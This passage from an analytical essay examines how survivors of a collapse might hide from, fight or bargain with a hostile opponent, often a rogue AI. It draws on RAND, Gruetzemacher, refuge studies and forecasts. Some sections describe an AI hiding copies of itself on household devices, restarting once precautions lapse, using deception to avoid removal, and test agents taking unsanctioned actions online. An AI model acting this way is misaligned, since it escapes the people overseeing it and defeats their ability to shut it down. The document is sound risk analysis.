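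That limit helps if the opponent is an AI. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, more than 500,000 times as much as a Z80 can address. A Z80 computer couldn't host the opponent, and an AI from the 2020s can't have altered a chip that left the factory in the 1980s. Survivors would still have to worry about the programs they load onto it.

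A compiler turns readable code into a program a machine can run. A corrupted one can insert hidden instructions into everything it produces, including new compilers. The free-software project Guix describes a defence in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. It builds more than 22,000 software packages up from a 357-byte program, short enough for a person to check byte by byte. The process still needs a modern computer and a 25-megabyte helper program that nobody can check in that way. A Collapse OS machine has so little software that one determined person could read all of it.

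### Jebari's refuge against an opponent that searches

Jebari designed his refuge for extinction events that nobody has foreseen. It would be underground and far from cities, with supplies for decades, indoor farms, fish tanks, and a small nuclear reactor that could run for 30 years without refuelling. Its residents, aged 18 to 40, would number about 150, a figure he takes from research on how many relationships one person can maintain. People would live there at all times, so the refuge would still work if a disaster gave no warning or a disease spread unnoticed. New residents would be drafted each year, much as jurors are, and would spend several weeks in quarantine before entering.

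Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, sets runaway AI aside as a case of "overkill", because a force that powerful would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. This is fair for an AI that can search the whole planet, but a damaged AI or a human group might miss a good refuge for decades, so refuge design is still worth examining.

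Permanent staffing remains valuable because nobody has to travel to the refuge after the attack begins, when the opponent could follow them. Distance from cities also helps if the opponent searches remote areas less thoroughly. But the old mines and unused government shelters that Jebari suggests converting appear on maps and in records that an AI could have copied before the collapse.

The yearly draft would make the refuge's location hard to keep secret. Jebari wants the location to be a state secret, but rotating 150 people a year for 30 years would leave about 4,500 people who had lived there. At the lowest leak rate in Grimes's study of conspiracies, the chance that someone reveals the location within those 30 years is roughly 24%, and at the highest rate a leak is practically certain. Five-year terms would cut the lower estimate to about 6%, but Jebari doubts that people would volunteer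 for very long stays.

The United States had a secret bunker for Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. According to Beckstead, a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s and it is no longer in use. An opponent that discovered a refuge would have no reason to announce it, so the residents might keep relying on a hiding place that was no longer secret.

The indoor farms may be the easiest part to detect. If 1% of the electricity for lamps ends up as food energy, feeding 150 people takes about 1.8 megawatts day and night. Nearly all of that becomes heat, about as much as 900 household heaters produce, and the reactor gives off more. The heat has to leave through air or water, where a thermal camera might detect it. Thirty years of grain for the same people would weigh about 1,150 tonnes and give off almost no heat. A refuge for this case would therefore rely much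 more on stored food, although its residents would have a dull diet and could stay only until the food ran out.

Jebari wants residents to be able to seal the refuge from inside, which would keep out infected visitors and armed crowds. Sealing it would do little against an opponent that can block the air vents and wait. Some medieval fortresses had secret escape routes, he notes, and a refuge would need one too, with food hidden some distance from the exit. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, stress independence from the surface, but residents prepared only for life underground would be in serious trouble if they had to flee.

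Jebari would also stock the refuge with solar panels and automated workshops so that its people could restart industry quickly after emerging. That makes sense if accidents and hunger are the main dangers to a small, exposed population. If an opponent is still active, a field of solar panels could reveal a group that had stayed hidden for decades, so the equipment should also come in small units that work indoors.

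### Contact between refuges and the decision to emerge

Refuges shouldn't transmit by radio from home, but their members could leave a small transmitter on a distant hill, with a timer to start it several days later. Messengers would be safer for most news, provided that they left letters at an agreed place and didn't know where the other refuge was. If a messenger had to prove where he came from, he could carry half of a torn card, and the other refuge could keep the matching half. This check needs no computer, but it fails if the opponent captures him with the card.

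Baum and colleagues say a good refuge should monitor the outside world because this helps residents decide when to leave. Jebari worries that people with relatives outside might open the door too early. He suggests that a signal such as a stock-market crash could lock the door for a limited time, or that opening it could require a majority vote. An AI could fake or suppress a market signal, so residents would do better to rely on several kinds of evidence they had gathered themselves.

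A vote within one refuge also doesn't account for the danger to the others. Suppose ten refuges each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the opponent has gone. The chance that at least one emerges too early is about 65%, and its people could lead the opponent to look for other refuges. To reduce this risk, a refuge could let a majority of its residents approve sending out a few scouts, but also require agreement from neighbouring refuges before lighting a large furnace. A neighbour that has died out can't reply, so the others would have to count silence as consent after a year or two.

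### Havens for alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. One informal proposal would preserve this research through a collapse and let researchers continue it afterwards. Volunteers would place copies around the world, some on paper, which can last 500 years in good conditions. Researchers on a prepared list would travel to havens where other residents could grow or catch enough food to support them. If the collapse delayed powerful AI by decades or centuries, researchers could spend that time on theory, and whoever rebuilt computers would know more about how to make AI safe.

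The proposal assumes that civilisation collapses before anyone builds a very powerful AI. If a misaligned AI caused the collapse and is still running, the research could help survivors predict its behaviour and avoid building another like it. But an AI that wants no rivals would have a particular reason to kill the researchers, since they would be the people most able to build a competing system that serves human aims. A list of researchers and their travel plans would help it find them. They would need several small havens, and no list should cover them all. Researchers without modern computers also couldn't test most of their ideas.

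According to the proposal, updates on the havens would probably not be published even if the work went well, because attention seemed likely to do more harm than good. This secrecy protects the havens, but outsiders can't tell whether any exist, and a researcher whom nobody contacted before the collapse will never find one.

### Does publishing the plan help the opponent?

An opponent can read whatever survivors can read. Developers train AI systems on vast amounts of public text, so an AI may well know every published suggestion for hiding from it, and a hostile group could buy the same books survivors use. If the best-known manual recommends caves near streams, the opponent will search those first.

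Keeping the plan secret has serious drawbacks, though. Preparers can't brief survivors on it in advance because nobody knows who they will be. A secret plan also gets less criticism, so its mistakes are more likely to remain until someone depends on it. Criticism is especially valuable here because hardly anyone has tested any of these ideas.

Cryptographers have long preferred methods that stay safe when the enemy knows them. Maniatis and colleagues quote the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie: "The secret to strong security: less reliance on secrets." For recovery, that means publishing the methods and keeping the specific choices private. Everyone can know how a threshold scheme works without learning any of the shares. A manual could describe 20 kinds of hiding place and tell each group to choose among the suitable ones by rolling dice, so someone who has read the manual would still have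 20 kinds of place to search. LOCKSS applies the same idea by choosing its voters at random.

Some advice loses its value once the opponent knows it. Disguising a forge as a bakery works only until the opponent checks bakeries, and a published list of weak points in a power grid helps attackers more than repair crews. Preparers might share such advice in person and publish the measures that take the opponent effort to overcome even when it expects them, such as distance, scattered sites and many copies.

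Preparers who don't know what the opponent will want have to mix these designs. Precautions against an opponent that wants to kill everyone also protect people in most other cases, but they slow recovery the most.

| Opponent's aim | Archives | Kits | Refuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone | Small hidden copies without markers, and a full account of the opponent | Quiet hand tools that need no smoke or radio | Small, secret and scattered, with stored food and a hidden exit |
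| Preventing industry | Farming and medical books in public, industrial books in hidden copies | Tools that pass for farm equipment, and furnaces that run for a day and go cold | Ordinary farming villages with concealed workshops |
| Preventing rivals | Most books in public, with hidden copies on weapons, electronics and AI | Efficient tools for farming and small-scale metalwork, and simple offline computers | Open settlements for most people, and separate hidden homes for those with military or AI skills |
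| Something else, with harm as a side effect | Copies in many regions, away from ore, ports and large rivers | Efficient tools that people can load onto carts | Sites on land the opponent has no use for, with plans to move |

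## Could survivors defeat the opponent, bargain with it or live within its limits?

Hidden archives and portable forges don't remove the opponent. If survivors can't outlast it or hide from it permanently, they have to defeat it, reach an agreement with it, or live within the limits it sets. Most published work on defeating an AI assumes a government with working armies, networks and data centres, so survivors could use only part of that work.

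### What a government could try against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens so many people that extreme collateral damage might be acceptable.

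One measure is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to ruin many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be shielded about as well. Long power lines pick up far more of the pulse, so the attack could black out hospitals and water pumps while the AI's chips survived.

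A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could hold at once, and suggests that authorities who knew where the AI was running would do better to cut the power there.

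Survivors could try to shut down the global internet to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. The easiest target may be the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because 12 organisations run its central servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail about a day after those servers went offline, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and connect without the directory. Disconnecting cables would be more thorough but probably isn't feasible, since there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points, as well as private links and satellites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove it without using the internet.

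The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power it needs, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but nobody has built them. A hunting program under tight human control might lose to a less restricted opponent, and one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI. The hunting program's main advantage is that its owners could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

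A large pulse attack or a long internet shutdown could cause a collapse. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, people would then have to fight it without the power and communications they needed. Vermeer therefore says a pulse attack makes sense only if it would hurt the AI's ability to pursue its goals more than humanity's ability to survive and respond.

### When regaining control is costly and when it is impossible

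*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides cases in which an AI operates outside anyone's control into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. It takes its definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Where control can be regained, governments need a plan to contain the AI, remove it and then recover. Where it can't, no response will work, so people have to take precautions beforehand. Engineers could, for example, build robots that stop unless people regularly renew their authorisation, and power stations that people can always shut down by hand.

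The extremely damaging cases include accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, and deliberate resistance by an AI. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs for accidents and increasingly severe steps against a resisting AI, from isolating one system, to shutting down networks and groups of data centres, to shutting down power and production. The last step could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, so it would be justified only if the danger were even worse.

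Incidents so far have been far milder. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Staff controlled the machines, so they were able to end the runs and isolate the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. Survivors of a collapse would not have that control.

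Containing an AI doesn't remove it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when people relax their precautions. If an AI has hidden 20 complete copies of itself and searchers have a 95% chance of finding each one, they have only a 36% chance of finding them all. With 100 copies, the chance is below 1%.

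People could avoid this problem by never reconnecting the old networks and computers, or by replacing them entirely. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage is close to existential, because they would be too tempted to restore what they had. After a collapse there would be less to restore, and survivors would have to build many of their machines from scratch anyway. They could make these machines too simple to host a large AI.

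Whether defeating the opponent is difficult or impossible can also change after a collapse. Once most of an AI's drones have broken, a few dozen people might be able to dislodge it, even if no army could have done so in the first year. If it builds new factories instead, survivors who could have stopped it early may later be unable to.

### What survivors could still do

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide, though it may need fewer to operate locally. Governments can order people to shut down most of this infrastructure, but survivors would have to reach it on foot.

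| What the AI needs | What a government could do | What survivors could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Shut down individual sites or whole regions | Find the few still running and damage them |
| Networks | Disconnect cables and exchanges | Disable the last working antennas |
| Robots | Recall them or switch them off | Trap single machines and keep the parts |
| Factories | Stop production | Carry off the scrap and spare parts the AI would need |
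| Power | Shut down the grid | Disconnect the dam or solar field that supplies the AI |

Without industry, survivors would lose most of the measures in Vermeer's paper. They wouldn't have warheads or the data centres to run programs that hunt the AI, and the collapse itself would have shut down much of the internet. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they would be hard to use against an AI spread around the world. These measures would suit an AI that has shrunk to a few sites.

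Cutting the power would also do much less collateral damage than it would today. Shutting down a distant dam wouldn't affect a village that has no electricity, but an AI that depends on the dam may stop running. Vermeer's condition, that an attack must hurt the AI more than it hurts people, is therefore easier to meet after a collapse. But survivors would have difficulty reaching the dam, because they would first have to find it, travel to it and get past whatever guards it.

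Whether survivors should attack the opponent depends on how likely they are to recover by hiding. Let *h* be the chance that they eventually recover if they keep hiding, and *f* the chance that they recover after a failed attack. If a successful attack would guarantee recovery, attacking is better when its chance of success is greater than (*h* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose a failed attack leaves a 4% chance of recovery. In the earlier example with constant search capacity, a hidden settlement growing at 10% a year had a 37% chance of recovery, so an attack would need at least a 34% chance of success to be worthwhile. If the AI's search capacity is decaying and hiding offers a 95% chance of recovery, an attack would need about a 95% chance of success. But if search capacity is growing and *h* is close to zero, a raid with a 10% chance of success may be the best option left. In practice, the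 thresholds would be somewhat higher because other dangers would remain after a victory.

A failed raid could also endanger people who never heard of the plan, because the AI may start searching for settlements that it had previously ignored.

### How human groups have ended

The evidence about defeating human groups is much better. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) covers groups active between 1968 and 2006. According to RAND's summary, 268 of the 648 groups had ended, 136 had splintered and 244 were still active.

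| Main reason the group ended | Share of the 268 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| It reached a political settlement | 43% | 115 |
| Police and intelligence agencies broke it up | 40% | 107 |
| It achieved its goals | 10% | 27 |
| Military force defeated it | 7% | 19 |

Most of the groups that settled had narrow goals, which a government could partly satisfy. RAND expected no such settlement with al-Qaeda, which wanted to overthrow several governments and unite their countries under religious rule. Survivors would have even less to negotiate with a group that wants everyone dead, though one that objects to a particular mine or army might accept a compromise.

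Politics and policing account for 83% of the endings, and both usually depend on a state. Police need informers, records, courts and prisons, and a political settlement needs a government that can change a law or share power. A village of 200 has none of these. It could send armed men after its attackers, but armed force ended the fewest groups.

Insurgent groups may be a closer comparison, because some fight governments that control only part of a country. Of those that ended, nearly half reached a settlement, a quarter won and 19% were defeated by military forces. Armed force therefore works better against large, organised groups than against small secret ones, but the large groups also win more often. After a collapse, a band of a few hundred people might be stronger than any government within reach. The comparison is still loose, because Jones and Libicki studied groups that wanted political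 change and usually claimed to act for a wider population, while survivors might face people who want neither power nor followers.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, ended mainly because of police work, and survivors could copy some of the methods the police used. Neighbouring villages could exchange descriptions of attackers, protect informants, and question prisoners instead of killing them. They could also offer land and a pardon to anyone who leaves the group. RAND warns that military campaigns that kill civilians can turn the population against the government, and a militia that burned the wrong village could create new enemies in the same way.

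### What survivors could offer

Even a much stronger opponent might prefer a deal to a long search for hidden settlements. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because both sides lose by fighting, both should usually prefer some settlement to war. He gave three main reasons they may fail to reach one: each side may hide its strength, the thing they want may be impossible to divide, or one side may be unable to promise convincingly to keep its word later.

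Survivors could offer labour, especially to an AI that still needs people to maintain its machines. They could agree not to build furnaces or weapons and allow inspections to prove it. They could also stop raiding the opponent's supplies, or help it against a rival. An AI that cared slightly about people might accept less in return for leaving them alone.

Survivors can also use threats to bargain. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines an AI of roughly human ability that has escaped from its developers but hasn't built a more capable successor, because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. The post considers kill switches as leverage over such an AI. After a collapse, people who controlled the dam that powered an AI would have similar leverage, but only until the AI found another power source.

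A deal lasts only while the stronger party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Suppose each year of the deal is worth *v* to the opponent, and the chance that the deal survives from one year to the next is *q*. The expected value of keeping it is *v* / (1 − *q*). If *v* is 1 and *q* is 95%, the deal is worth 20, so an opponent that could gain 10 by killing the survivors and taking their land should keep the deal. If *q* is 80%, the deal is worth 5, and the opponent should break it.

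Both numbers can change. An AI that builds enough repair robots no longer needs human mechanics, so *v* falls. Survivors can see this coming and have a reason to sabotage the robots, and the AI can foresee the sabotage. The deal may therefore break down years before the AI could manage without people. The opponent may also turn on a settlement that is growing stronger, even if its members have kept every promise.

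Gruetzemacher notes that a contained AI might use persuasion or deception to avoid removal, and negotiations would give it a chance to do both. It could also learn from the talks how many people survived and what they fear, so survivors should keep any messages short.

### The Jamaican Maroon treaties

The Maroons of Jamaica, who had escaped slavery or descended from people who had, reached terms with a much stronger colonial power. In the 1730s they fought the British from forested mountains and steep limestone country, where soldiers struggled to find them. They numbered perhaps a thousand, in a colony that held about 100,000 people in slavery. The war was expensive for the colony, and Maroon raids kept planters out of large areas. Soldiers, in turn, burned the Maroons' crops and attacked their towns.

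In March 1739 Cudjoe, who led the Maroons in western Jamaica, signed a treaty with the British colony. Its terms suggest what a powerful opponent might ask of survivors.

| Terms for Cudjoe's people | A comparable term for survivors |
|---|---|
| They would be free and own 1,500 acres | The opponent leaves the village and its fields alone |
| They could raise livestock and sell certain crops, which did not include sugar | They can farm and practise approved crafts |
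| They had to return people who escaped slavery later, and fight rebels | They have to report or attack other settlements that build furnaces |
| They had to keep roads open to their town | They have to remain easy to reach |
| Two white men would live among them | They have to accept sensors or inspectors |
| The governor would eventually choose their leader | The opponent controls their government |

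The eastern Maroons, under Quao, accepted a similar treaty later in 1739, and the colony then granted land to the followers of Nanny, another of their leaders. The treaties gave the Maroons legal freedom almost a century before Britain abolished slavery. They also turned the Maroons against other people trying to escape slavery. In 1760, Maroon fighters helped suppress a large revolt by enslaved people, and one fighter killed Tacky, a leader of the revolt.

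Peace at Trelawny Town, the largest western settlement, lasted 56 years. In 1795 a court had two men from the town flogged for stealing pigs, which angered the town and added to complaints about land. The dispute became a war, and the colony brought in tracking dogs from Cuba. The British general promised the Maroons that the colony would not deport them if they surrendered. The governor said that most had surrendered too late to qualify, and the colony deported more than 500 people to Nova Scotia. Many moved to Sierra Leone in 1800. Accompong, another western town, sided with the colony in the war and still exists.

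By 1795 the balance had shifted toward the colony, which held roughly three times as many people in slavery as in 1739. Planters had cleared much of the nearby forest, and the roads that the Maroons had agreed to maintain could carry troops. Survivors should therefore be especially wary of terms that make a later attack easier. The Maroons gave up their safety by accepting roads and resident officials, but they got two generations of peace in return and might have lost the war if they had kept fighting.

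The comparison with the Maroons is most useful for an opponent that can't easily search difficult country. It is weaker for an AI that needs nothing from people, because the colony signed partly to get the Maroons' help in controlling a much larger enslaved population.

### Does life under a permanent ceiling count as recovery?

Some opponents might let people live in peace as long as they never build factories. If that limit on technology were permanent, survivors would not have recovered, even if their villages were healthy and well governed.

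The philosopher Nick Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses the term for extinction and for any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. One of his categories is permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. They might lose most of today's technology and never regain it, stop advancing at some higher level, or collapse again and again.

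Toby Ord, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. A collapse that people could eventually reverse would not qualify, however many people it killed. Ord also describes unrecoverable dystopias, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. Villages under an opponent's permanent control might fit either description, depending on how much they had lost and how badly the opponent treated them. Gruetzemacher likewise expects that cases where humanity cannot regain control would vary in severity, and that some would leave humanity locked into a worse future rather than extinct.

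These accounts depend on what makes the future valuable. For Bostrom, much of what people stand to lose is the enormous number of lives that advanced technology could make possible. Someone who cares mainly about whether people live well and govern themselves might see little tragedy in a peaceful farming world. But they should still object if a machine or an armed group makes that choice for everyone and their descendants.

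A ceiling also leaves people exposed to disasters that technology could prevent, such as an asteroid strike. The larger danger is probably the opponent itself, because it could change its mind or decide the villages were in its way. Suppose a million people live under the ceiling, with an average lifespan of 60 years, so about 17,000 are born each year. If the only danger were natural extinction, which Ord puts at about 1 in 10,000 per century, their society would last a million years on average and about 17 billion people would be born. If the opponent also had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, the society would last about 1,000 years on average and about 17 million people would be born.

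### The case for a safe, modest life

Seventeen million lives are still worth a great deal. People deciding whether to accept a ceiling would also have children to feed, and a philosopher's estimate of lives in the distant future would be a poor reason for them to fight a hopeless battle. Ord and Bostrom can agree with this, because a ceiling may be an existential catastrophe and still be much better than extinction.

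Survivors who lived within the opponent's limits could still be better off than people in the Middle Ages. Before modern medicine, close to half of all children died before adulthood, but survivors of a collapse would know about germs, clean water and vaccination. Edward Jenner needed no factory in 1796 to vaccinate a boy against smallpox with material from a cowpox sore. People could also have books, music, schools and elections. They would still lack many medicines and operations, and a failed harvest could kill people whom railways and fertiliser would have saved.

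Limits that seem permanent may turn out to be temporary. The opponent's machines may fail, its members may lose interest, or survivors may find a weakness they had missed. Accepting limits can then be a way of waiting, with less hardship than hiding in a forest. How much this helps recovery depends on the terms. A ban on blast furnaces leaves people able to start again later, but if they have to burn their technical books or let the opponent choose their leaders, they may be unable to use the opportunity when it comes.

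Survivors who hoped for such an opportunity would have to tell their children why the village had no furnace. Otherwise, people might keep to the limit out of custom even after the opponent had gone. But explaining it would also carry a risk, because some people in each generation would want to test whether the opponent was still there, and one of them might light a furnace too early.

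## Is preparing for this case worth the cost?

Money spent on hidden archives and scattered refuges can't also be spent on work that might prevent the collapse. The strongest objection to this spending is that it helps only against an opponent of intermediate ability, while prevention, if it works, helps against opponents of any strength. A very capable AI would find the refuges anyway, and an opponent too weak to search for them would hardly disturb an ordinary recovery.

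### Why critics would spend the money on prevention

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous forum writer, predicts in a post about billionaires' bunkers that a very capable AI would leave "no escape, no last refuge, and no survivors." On this view, the AI would search for the last survivors even if humanity had only a minute chance of returning, because it could remove that chance so easily. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, gives a reason to think the search would be easy, since it expects such a system to far exceed people in economic, scientific and military ability.

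Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares hold that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. If they are right, a refuge would have no survivors to protect. Yudkowsky wants to stop companies from building such AI. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he wrote in 2023 that countries breaking limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres. Toby Ord makes a more general case for prevention in *The Precipice*, arguing that humanity can't learn to handle existential catastrophes by trial and error because it could not recover from the first one.

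These arguments are convincing for an AI that has already won and can search the whole planet with little effort. They don't show that every AI able to cause a collapse would be that strong, and RAND's extinction study found that today's systems would lose the people who keep them running. Even a pessimistic contributor to the forum discussion *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet*, who thinks that "Bunkers likely won't work", believes that people with stone tools might last for some time in a remote forest with nothing worth mining underneath. They would survive without recovering, which offers little hope to anyone planning to restart industry.

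At the other extreme, thirty raiders with rifles or an AI with one failing data centre would still be dangerous to a village. But a militia and a few lookouts could counter much of the threat, and settlements that hid their furnaces from an opponent this weak would slow their own recovery and gain very little protection.

### Do existing refuges leave anything to add?

Beckstead treats building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover in ways other survivors can't. He doubts the last part most, because many people already live or work in places that would serve as refuges. These places seem less reassuring if a hostile agent is searching for survivors.

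| Existing refuge | What it offers | Weakness against an opponent that searches |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss bunkers | Room for the whole population, with food for about 4.5 months | Building records show where they are, and people have to come out within months |
| Private shelters | Room for about 10,000 people, by one company's estimate | Customer records and building work could reveal them |
| American nuclear submarines | 59 vessels in 2014, typically with over 100 people each, able to stay underwater for more than 90 days | They are hard to find at sea, but crews have to land for food |
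| Isolated peoples | More than 100 groups that live largely without outside contact | Governments and researchers know roughly where many of them live |

The figures in the middle column are Beckstead's, and some are more than ten years old. He concedes that someone determined to kill everyone could seek out the isolated peoples, but he thinks few catastrophes would involve that special effort. An omnicidal opponent would make that effort.

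Isolated peoples would have a better chance against an opponent that objects only to industry, since they have none. But they might never build any. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's argument that modern industry depended on an unusual set of scientific and commercial habits in Europe, and might never have arisen without them. If Mokyr is right, humanity could survive through these groups and still not recover.

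Beckstead is right that a few new refuges would add almost nothing to the world's stock of people, food, tools or farming skills. His argument is weaker for secrecy, as he recognises. He thinks the most promising thing a new refuge could add is isolation, or a group of people who are already organised and have food, materials and skills in one place. In a famine, a secret and well-stocked refuge might be the only place where nobody fought over the food. Secrecy is more valuable against an active opponent, provided the opponent can't search everywhere.

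A reader of *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, a call for volunteers to plan refuges, asked in what share of possible futures a bunker would have to be well hidden, for instance because automated weapons were seeking targets. There seems to be no reliable estimate, though a good one would settle much of the argument about refuge design.

### What forecasters thought in 2022 and think now

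The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They debated in teams and won rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers scored long-range forecasts partly by how well each person predicted what the others would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer figures from a different panel, surveyed in May and June 2026.

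| Median forecast for 2100 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% | No comparable figure |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% | No comparable figure |

Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that sceptics on one team pointed to about two million people living in the Sahara and roughly ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, when 5,000 survivors would be enough to avoid extinction as the tournament defined it. Sceptics on another team compared remote villagers to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to exterminate them. Some also expected the major military powers to attack an AI while it was still trying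 to take over mines and factories.

Those who gave higher forecasts suggested that, besides acting to protect itself or gain resources, an AI might cool the planet to suit its computers, or that rival AIs might fight each other and kill people as a side effect. When they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters raised their extinction forecast to 1% and experts to 6%.

The tournament's two columns suggest that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast implies that a catastrophe would end in extinction about 18% of the time for superforecasters and 25% for experts. These figures are only a rough guide, since a ratio of two medians isn't anyone's forecast. A disaster that kills 10% of people may fall well short of a collapse, and the tournament's AI questions didn't cover whether the AI would still be active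 afterwards.

It is unclear which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. That doesn't show how accurate either group will be over 75 years.

The 2026 panel's 10% figure is for a scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. The range between the figures covers most of the disagreement in the 2022 tournament, so they don't show that experts have become much more worried about this kind of catastrophe. Members of the new panel disagreed partly about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one.

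Researchers have expressed more concern in surveys, but about a broader set of outcomes. In a survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about 10% of the researchers invited had responded. Some individuals are more worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

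A high forecast of extinction is a reason to spend more on prevention, but it doesn't make refuges more useful, because refuges can't help people who are certain to die. The value of these plans depends on the chance of a collapse that leaves both survivors and an active opponent, which none of these forecasts estimates.

### Dividing money between prevention and recovery

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a way to compare the options. They write the probability that a threat causes extinction as

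*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe finally leads to extinction. They include cases in which the catastrophe doesn't kill everyone but prevents a long-term recovery. For the present question, *e* can therefore stand for the chance that survivors never recover.

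Halving any one of the three factors halves *p*. The paper recommends finding the factor that a given sum of money can halve the most times, and being wary of factors close to 100%, which are usually hard to reduce. For example, an asteroid strike large enough to cause a catastrophe would almost certainly have global effects, so it makes more sense to deflect asteroids or secure food supplies than to contain the damage after the impact.

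The table applies this method to three opponents over a century. The numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. The last two columns show what might happen if people spent a fixed sum on hidden archives, portable tools and small refuges.

| Opponent | *c* | *g* | *e* | *p* | *e* after preparing | Fall in *p*, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, such as a terrorist group | 20% | 1% | 10% | 0.02% | 9% | 0.002 |
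| Middling, such as a damaged AI | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 40% | 0.1 |
| Overwhelming, such as a superintelligence | 5% | 90% | 99% | 4.5% | 98.9% | 0.005 |

About 94% of the benefit comes from preparing for the middling opponent, although the overwhelming one accounts for most of the danger. Against a superintelligence, *e* is almost 100%, and no plausible refuge would halve it. Greenblatt's more hopeful estimates don't change this much, because they are about survival rather than recovery.

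Suppose the same sum, spent on prevention, cut every *c* by a tenth. Against the middling opponent alone, this would reduce *p* by 0.05 percentage points, half as much as preparing would. But people can't know in advance which opponent they will face, and prevention also reduces the danger from a superintelligence. Its total benefit would be about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times that of preparing.

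If these numbers are anywhere near right, the first money should therefore go to prevention, but not necessarily the whole budget. Prevention gets harder once people have done the cheapest and most effective work, and in this example preparing becomes the better use of the next sum once spending it on prevention would cut *c* by less than about 2%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly conclude that a large enough budget should support all three layers, but they don't work out how to divide money between different threats, which is most of the difficulty here. Someone who thinks middling opponents are very unlikely should spend almost nothing preparing for them, and no one has good evidence about how likely they are.

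### Which measures also help in an ordinary collapse?

Preparations are easier to justify if they would also help after a pandemic or a nuclear war. Paper manuals kept in many places, hand tools that a village can mend, and several people trained in each trade would be useful whether or not anyone attacked. Beckstead conjectures that similar measures would achieve more than refuges. He lists biosecurity, nuclear security, ways to expand food production quickly, and general stocks of skills, equipment and food for rebuilding, but doesn't set out the case in detail.

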